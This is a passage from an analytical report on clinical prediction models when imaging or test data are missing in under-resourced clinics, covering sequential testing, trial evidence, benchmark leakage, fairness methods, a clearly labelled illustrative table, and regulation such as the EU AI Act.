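Sequential testing starts with cheap data and adds a costly test only if its result could change what the doctor does. Suppose a treatment is worth giving when the risk of disease is at least 20%. The costly test detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a negative result divides them by 9.

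A 20% risk means odds of 0.25. A positive result can raise a patient's risk to 20% only if the starting odds are at least 0.25/9 = 0.028, which is a risk of 2.7%. A negative result can lower a patient's risk below 20% only if the starting odds are less than 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is a risk of 69%. The test can therefore change treatment only for patients with a predicted risk between 2.7% and 69%.

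| Risk from cheap data | Risk after a positive test | Risk after a negative test | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% | Neither test nor treat |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | Test |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | Test |
| 80% | 97% | 31% | Treat without testing |

The range would be narrower in practice, because a test near either limit rarely changes the decision and still costs money.

If the clinic cannot get the test, patients with a 1% or 80% risk of disease lose nothing, but those in the middle are worse off. Without the test, the doctor treats none of 100 patients with a 10% risk, although ten have the disease. With it, the doctor would treat nine of those ten. Without the test, the doctor treats all 100 patients with a 50% risk, 50 of them needlessly. With it, the doctor would treat only five needlessly but would miss five cases.

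Clinics with the least data are likely to have the most patients in this middle range, because their models are worse at separating high risks from low ones. A model may also underestimate risk. If it estimates 2.5% for a patient whose true risk is 5%, the patient falls below the lower limit and nobody orders the test.

Some treatments require a test whatever the predicted risk. *Localized AI for stroke care in LMICs* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that guidelines require a brain scan, usually CT, before doctors try to restore blood flow after a stroke. The scan checks for bleeding, which a clot-dissolving drug could make much worse. Between 6 and 24 hours after a stroke, doctors need more advanced imaging to decide whether to remove a clot, so a hospital without that imaging cannot offer the procedure to patients who arrive late.

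For Alzheimer's disease, Zhao and colleagues propose starting with the patient's history, memory and functional assessment, structural imaging and routine laboratory tests. Doctors would add a blood biomarker test to settle a specific uncertainty, and reserve PET or spinal-fluid tests for cases that are unresolved, atypical or relevant to treatment. A clinic without a scanner could not complete the first step.

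#### A sequence that missed cases and cost more

Reither and colleagues tested sequential screening in their tuberculosis trial. In the simple version, everyone with an X-ray score above a single threshold had a sputum test. The other version used two thresholds. People below the lower one had no further tests, and people above the upper one had a sputum test. Those in between had a blood test for C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation, and had a sputum test only if their level was above 5 mg/L. The researchers hoped the blood test would reduce the number of expensive sputum tests without missing cases. They applied both versions to the same participants, so differences between groups could not explain the results.

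| | X-ray alone | X-ray, then CRP |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of the 73 that at least one version found | 69 | 60 |
| Cases found only by this version | 13 | 4 |
| Cost per case found | $5,454 | $7,486 |

The version with the blood test found four extra cases because its lower threshold let more people through to further testing. But it missed 13 others, whose CRP was too low to lead to a sputum test. By the trial's counts, it would have needed about 2,800 sputum tests instead of 4,500, but also about 6,600 blood tests. The researchers estimated that giving everyone a sputum test would have cost $6,961 per case found, less than the sequence with the blood test. An intermediate test is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs and rarely rules out people who are ill.

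The trial's participants also had better access to testing than most patients in such areas, because the team brought the X-ray machines and sputum tests. Even so, 46 people who needed a sputum test could not produce a sample.

### Supplying the missing test

For patients stuck in the middle of a sequence, the remedy is to bring the test to them. Low-field MRI could do this for brain scans. *Low field, high impact* (Jones, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) defines it as MRI at 0.1 tesla or less, compared with 1.5 or 3 tesla in standard hospital scanners. The machines are smaller, use much less power and need little shielding, and staff can wheel some to the bedside. The weaker field gives a weaker signal, so the images show detail only down to about 2 or 3 mm, contrast between tissues is lower, and scans can take longer. Researchers have still used it to examine patients with stroke, bleeding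 in the brain, epilepsy and hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain).

Commercial low-field MRI scanners often cost more than $300,000 and also need the manufacturer's maintenance contract. Jones and colleagues describe hospitals that receive MRI machines with short support packages, cannot afford to renew the support, and end up with broken machines, which makes health systems wary of buying more. They recommend open designs that local engineers can repair and adapt. At one site, staff could not move a supposedly portable scanner between floors because the building had no lift. Even at the hospital in Blantyre, which had a low-field scanner, some children never had the scan their doctors requested.

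A model trained on 3-tesla images may also make errors on low-field ones, just as the tuberculosis scores varied between X-ray machines. Developers therefore need to test an existing model on scans from the new machine.

Other tests are cheaper to supply. A portable X-ray machine with software, accessories and an extended warranty costs up to $100,000. In March 2026, WHO (2026) urged countries to adopt near-patient tuberculosis tests and tongue swabs. Swabs could help people like the 46 who could not cough up a sample.

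### Do tolerant models weaken the case for equipment?

The strongest argument for models that tolerate missing data is that patients need care now. A scanner can take years to fund and install, and it can then break down, while a retrained model can run on data that a clinic already collects. In the earlier example, a remedy that recovered half of the lost sensitivity found 50 more cases in group B. Well-equipped hospitals also have missing data, because uploads fail and records are held elsewhere, and buying scanners would not fix that. Withholding a better prediction to keep pressure on funders would harm today's patients for the sake of equipment that might never arrive.

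The opposing concern is that a model that tolerates missing modalities can make second-tier care look acceptable. It gives every patient a score, so a hospital's coverage reaches 100% and its statistics no longer show that it lacks a scanner. It can also change the result of a cost calculation. Suppose supplying the missing modality to everyone in group B would cost $500,000, and a funder will pay up to $7,500 for each extra case found.

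| | Without a tolerant model | With a tolerant model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found before the purchase | 700 | 750 |
| Cases found after the purchase | 800 | 800 |
| Cost per extra case | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Does the funder pay? | Yes | No |
| Cases found in the end | 800 | 750 |

The model finds more cases at first, but in the end 50 fewer cases are found in group B than if nobody had introduced it. The calculation also undervalues the equipment because it counts only better predictions, while a CT scanner also lets doctors treat strokes, which no risk score can do.

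The funder could reply that $500,000 spent elsewhere at $7,500 per case would find 67 cases, more than the 50 that group B loses. This is a good answer if the money reaches the same patients or others who are equally badly served, but a poor one if it goes to a hospital that already has a scanner.

Practitioners have seen similar pressures with real equipment. Min and colleagues warn that buyers often underestimate the limits of portable X-ray machines, particularly in countries where few hospitals have X-ray, and insist that portable units should not replace fixed ones in hospitals. They base this warning on field experience and give no figures for how often this happens.

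A model that tolerates missing tests could also help a clinic argue for equipment. In the sequential example, a program could count the patients whose predicted risk fell between 2.7% and 69% and who could not get the test. A clinic could then show a funder that the test might have changed treatment for, say, 400 patients last year. The program would have to keep count from the start, and the total would be too low if the model underestimated risk at that clinic.

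This makes withholding tolerant models hard to justify, but how funders and doctors respond to them still has to be tested. If a health ministry introduced a model district by district in random order, researchers could compare equipment budgets, working scanners and scans per 1,000 patients in districts with and without it over several years. They would also need to track whether any money saved stayed with the same clinics. A hospital could test the effect on doctors by randomly varying whether they see the score when a modality is missing, and comparing how many patients they refer for the missing test. The most direct evidence would come from giving some clinics the model, some the equipment and some both, and comparing how many patients get the right treatment and how many die.

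## Whether the remedies have been tested across health systems

The fourth premise is that remedies could prevent these losses. One remedy, designing software around a test that clinics can supply, has results from the patients concerned, because health workers have used the tuberculosis software in slums and villages. Researchers have tested imputation and models that accept incomplete inputs mostly on a few research datasets, and many studies that combine records with X-rays use data from a single hospital.

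### One hospital in Boston

Yin and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Caruso and colleagues all used records from the Boston teaching hospital behind the MIMIC databases. *MedMod* (Elsharief, Shurrab and colleagues, 2025) had already compared ways of fusing records and chest X-rays on MIMIC. Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of different hospitals, because their data reflect the same ordering habits and archive gaps.

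The Boston hospital where CareBench's data were collected has X-ray machines, so a stay usually lacks an X-ray because nobody ordered one in the time window or because the image is not in the linked collection. No split of these data can reproduce a clinic where every patient lacks an X-ray because there is no machine.

The CareBench data are also more complete than the hospital's own. Yin and colleagues started with 73,181 intensive-care stays and kept 26,947. Most of the stays they removed were shorter than 48 hours, but they also removed 980 for lacking a discharge note. The gaps in X-rays occur naturally, but the dataset excludes the patients with the least documentation.

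A model can pass a fairness check at one hospital without having been tested on missing modalities. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports that all 16 subgroups in its MIMIC-IV data met its fairness thresholds. AUROC differed by 0.011 between racial groups and 0.030 between insurance groups, which the paper attributes to differences in the complexity of patients' conditions. It also warns that results from one academic centre may not hold in community and rural hospitals.

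Even a test on the same hospital's data may reuse patients from the training data. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, audited a benchmark of 29,083 MIMIC X-rays from 10,479 patients. Its developers had divided the data by X-ray, so one patient's X-rays could be in both the training and test sets, with the same health record and diagnoses. A lookup table that copied the diagnosis from the matching health record nearly equalled the best model. On patients absent from the training data, no model did better than labelling everyone as ill. Yin and colleagues avoided this overlap by keeping each patient in only one set.

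Farhadizadeh and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of multimodal medical models published up to 2023, and found that 47 (68%) used a public benchmark. The most common were ADNI, which holds Alzheimer's data (18 studies), and The Cancer Genome Atlas, which holds tumour data (8). Fifteen of the 69 studies dealt with missing modalities, mostly in neurology and oncology. Only 23 had public code. Another hospital would find it hard to repeat the 18 studies that had neither public code nor a public benchmark.

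ADNI and The Cancer Genome Atlas draw on many centres, so they avoid the problem of relying on a single hospital. But ADNI's participants are research volunteers whose scans are scheduled by the study, so its data cannot show what happens to people who live far from a scanner.

### Moving a model to another site

The ECG transfer test by Zheng and colleagues, described earlier, is one of the few tests that combine a new site with missing inputs. They trained the models on a German collection, PTB-XL, and tested them on patients from a Chinese one, Chapman-Shaoxing.

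The next table compares the AUROCs with those of the same designs trained on the Chinese collection. The locally trained models had the same share of leads missing in training as in testing.

| Model | Trained locally, all leads | Trained locally, half the leads | Moved from Germany, all leads | Moved from Germany, half the leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.832 | 0.799 |
| ShaSpec | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.753 |
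| Flex-MoE | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.729 | 0.658 |

Removing leads reduced performance one and a half to two and a half times as much in the transferred models as in the locally trained ones. The change of site may not be the only cause, because the transferred models were not trained with missing leads and so had more mismatch loss. ShaSpec was clearly the best of the three when trained locally, but CLIMB was the best after transfer, so a hospital that chose a model from local-training results could choose badly.

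CLIMB scored higher when it was trained on German data than when it was trained locally, perhaps because the German collection is twice as large. This is encouraging for hospitals with little data of their own. However, refitting the final layer required complete ECGs with known diagnoses from the new site, which a clinic that does not perform ECGs could not supply. Every patient in the experiment also had an ECG.

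A change of site can lower accuracy even when no data are missing. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of programs that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. In the 27 studies that tested a program at a new centre, accuracy fell by a median of 0.064. Eleven of the 78 compared results across groups of patients, and five found significant gaps of more than five percentage points. No study had tested on new patients a way to reduce such gaps.

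### Training for equal performance

Two recent methods train multimodal models to perform more equally across groups of patients. *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests one on three datasets, and *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests the other on MIMIC-III.

| Method and dataset | Modalities | Groups compared | Was a modality missing? |
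|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFair, FairVision (10,000 patients) | Two kinds of eye image | Sex, race | No |
| MultiFair, FairCLIP (10,000 patients) | Eye image and clinical note | Sex, race | No |
| MultiFair, CheXpert (187,841 X-ray studies) | Front and side chest X-rays | Sex | Side view, in about 83% of studies |
| FAME, MIMIC-III (33,721 patients) | Personal details, structured record, notes | Ethnicity, age, insurance | No |

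MultiFair adjusts how fast each modality's encoder learns, to stop one modality from dominating, and adds a penalty to the training error when AUROC differs between groups. It also multiplies each encoder's updates by a factor for fairness. For each group, the factor is

1 + δ × (average AUROC − group's AUROC) / τ

where δ sets the strength of the adjustment and τ is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. With the settings for sex on FairVision (δ = 0.4 and τ = 0.04), a group with an AUROC of 0.78 has a factor of 1.2 when the average is 0.80, and a group at 0.82 has a factor of 0.8.

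The program then averages the factors over the patients in each training batch. If the batch has equal numbers from the two groups, the average is exactly 1 and the adjustment has no effect. When the groups are similar in size, most of the method's effect must therefore come from the penalty.

Zubair and colleagues measured sensitivity at the threshold that correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. On FairVision, MultiFair detected glaucoma in 68.4% of men and 65.2% of women who had it. CGGM, a method that balances modalities without considering groups, detected it in 69.2% and 62.5%. The gap between men and women was about half as large with MultiFair, mainly because it found more cases among women. By AUROC, however, the gap was slightly larger with MultiFair (0.037 against 0.033), so which method looks fairer depends on the metric.

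CheXpert is the only one of these datasets with a missing modality, the side-view X-ray. Averaged over 13 findings, MultiFair's sensitivity was 46.9% for men and 46.6% for women, compared with 45.7% and 44.6% for a model that used only the front view. The gain is small, and a missing side view is a mild case of a missing modality, because a hospital that can take a front view has the equipment to take a side view.

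MultiFair also calculates its fairness adjustment only from patients who have every modality, so on CheXpert about 17% of the studies determine the adjustment for everyone. The main results combine patients with one view and patients with two, and the dataset has no information on race. Zubair and colleagues note that their method does not assume that modality availability differs between groups, but this difference is what matters for under-resourced patients.

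FAME gives more weight to modalities whose errors are spread evenly across groups. Its index is a group's error rate minus the overall error rate, divided by the larger of the overall error rate and the overall accuracy. If the model is wrong for 10% of all patients and 13% of those on Medicaid, the index for Medicaid is 0.03/0.9, or 3.3%.

An error rate counts a missed death and a false alarm equally. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, ten of whom die. If a model misses all ten deaths in one group, but finds all ten in the other while raising ten false alarms, its error rate is 10% in both groups and the index is zero. Hooman, Wu and their co-authors therefore also reported equalised odds, which compares sensitivity and false-alarm rates between groups and would show the difference.

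FAME predicted death with an AUPRC of 0.82 and an equalised-odds gap of 4.3%, against 0.74 and 6.9% for a model that weighted the modalities equally. Averaged over three prediction tasks, the full method reduced the index for ethnicity to 0.47%, from 5.31% for a simpler version that used only the fairness weights, but the index for insurance was almost the same in both versions (1.04% and 1.10%).

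Insurance is the attribute most closely related to access to care, but only 458 of the 33,721 patients paid for their own treatment. That leaves about 90 in the test set and perhaps nine deaths, too few to measure sensitivity. FAME also predicted long stays from the first 24 hours of data with an AUROC and an AUPRC of 1.00, which probably means that the inputs contained information about the outcome.

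### The study that is missing

A full test of the fourth premise would measure how well a remedy works at a site that did not supply the training data, for patients who lack a modality because of equipment, cost or distance. A search up to December 2026 found no such study.

The closest thing to a test across health systems is a simulation. *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026) created 1,000 artificial patients and assigned each a type of clinic and an income level. Imaging had a 45% chance of being missing at primary and rural clinics and a 10% chance at specialist hospitals. Low-income patients had records about 40% lower in quality than high-income patients did. The paper then compared groups in a separate set of 1,000 artificial patients.

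The simulation includes the variables that most real datasets lack, so it is useful for checking that an audit method works. But its rural patients differ from its city patients only in the ways the researchers programmed. If real rural patients arrive later in their illness, or if doctors skip scans for reasons nobody programmed, the simulation cannot show how the model would perform.

Rose, Barber and colleagues (2023) analysed the transcript of a Stanford conference on missing health data in *A Conference (Missingness in Action) to Address Missingness in Data and AI*. They argue that data may be missing more often for underserved patients and that methods for filling gaps work less well when the gaps are not random. These concerns are reasonable, but the conference did not measure either, so this expert opinion is no substitute for testing the remedies across health systems.

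### What an adequate test would measure

A research team could test a remedy as follows:

1. Choose clinics like those that would use the model, and keep their data out of the training set.
2. Fix the model, its threshold and the minimum acceptable results before looking at the clinics' data.
3. Include every eligible patient, with only the inputs available at the moment of prediction, and record why each missing modality is missing.
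4. Run a simple model on the same patients, using only data that everyone has.
5. Determine who had the disease without relying on the missing test. One speaker at the Stanford conference suggested using records of what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. If patients are likely to seek later care elsewhere, the team could instead give the missing test to a random sample of those whom the model did not flag.
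6. Report coverage, sensitivity and calibration for each availability pattern within each patient group.

The next table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like. The simple model uses only the health record and scores every patient. Both models raise the same number of false alarms in each row, and cases without a score count as missed. The last column is the number of cases the fusion model predicted divided by the number that occurred, among the patients it scored.

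| Patients and their data | Patients | Given a score by the fusion model | Cases | Found by the fusion model | Found by the simple model | Predicted ÷ actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-resourced, record and X-ray | 6,000 | 100% | 600 | 510 (85%) | 450 (75%) | 1.00 |
| Better-resourced, record only | 1,500 | 100% | 100 | 72 (72%) | 74 (74%) | 1.00 |
| Under-resourced, record and X-ray | 1,000 | 100% | 120 | 96 (80%) | 84 (70%) | 0.95 |
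| Under-resourced, record only | 1,500 | 80% | 180 | 72 (40%) | 117 (65%) | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 97% | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 725 (73%) | 0.92 |

Among under-resourced patients without an X-ray, the fusion model finds 40% of cases, while the simple model finds 65%. The bottom row alone would support using the fusion model, because it scores nearly everyone, finds more cases than the simple model and gives predictions that are only slightly too optimistic.

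Breaking the results down by only one factor would understate the failure. The fusion model's sensitivity is 56% for all under-resourced patients and 51% for all patients without an X-ray. In the full table, the model does fairly well on better-resourced patients without an X-ray, so the missing image alone cannot explain the failure. The model may have learned that patients without an X-ray are usually healthy, which is untrue where clinics have no X-ray machine.

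Using the simple model only for patients without an X-ray would raise the total from 750 cases to 797. A clinic could apply this rule without knowing a patient's income or insurance.

Average scores can hide failures in some groups of patients. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* tested three imaging models on chest scans for blood clots in the lungs. Their overall AUROCs were about 0.68, but for patients aged 18 to 40, two of the models scored 0.508, almost chance. The three models missed 63% to 80% of cases in that age group, compared with 31% to 41% among patients aged 75 to 90.

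The main difficulty with a detailed table is that it requires many patients. In the invented example, the 40% sensitivity is based on 180 cases, so its 95% interval is about plus or minus 7 points. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 370 cases, or 3,100 patients in that row alone. In the cohort of Liang and colleagues, one availability pattern had only five patients and another had none. In their work on heart ultrasounds, Bui and colleagues warn that AUROC can be impossible to calculate for small groups.

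Several clinics could pool their results, and researchers could combine rare patterns of missing modalities if they decided how to do so in advance. If a row still has too few cases, researchers should mark it "unknown", because leaving it out would make the model look safer than the evidence shows.

### Guidance and law

Existing guidance covers parts of this table. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024 for reporting on clinical prediction models, researchers should explain how they handled missing data, give performance for key subgroups, and describe how users should deal with inputs that are unavailable or of poor quality. Because these are separate items, a paper can satisfy all of them without reporting results for under-resourced patients who lack an X-ray.

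The STANDING Together recommendations, also from 2024, call for the people who assemble a dataset to document its limitations and whom it represents, and for developers to check performance in groups at risk of harm. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly recommended that makers of AI-enabled medical devices report performance in relevant subgroups.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further because it is law. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, Article 10 requires data that are sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose. It also requires developers to consider the geographical setting where people will use the system. Completeness and representativeness can conflict, since a developer who drops every patient without an X-ray gets a complete dataset that no longer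 represents rural clinics. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give performance for specific groups where appropriate.

A 2024 US federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers patient care decision support tools. As issued, it requires healthcare providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The duty concerns the inputs a tool has, so it gives hospitals little reason to check what happens when an input is missing. The listed characteristics do not include income, insurance type or rural location.

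Written requirements also don't ensure that developers publish the results. Of the 78 fetal ultrasound studies, 12 concerned a device that regulators had cleared or certified. Only four of those reported both the calibration results needed for the device's approved use and its performance when it could decline uncertain cases.
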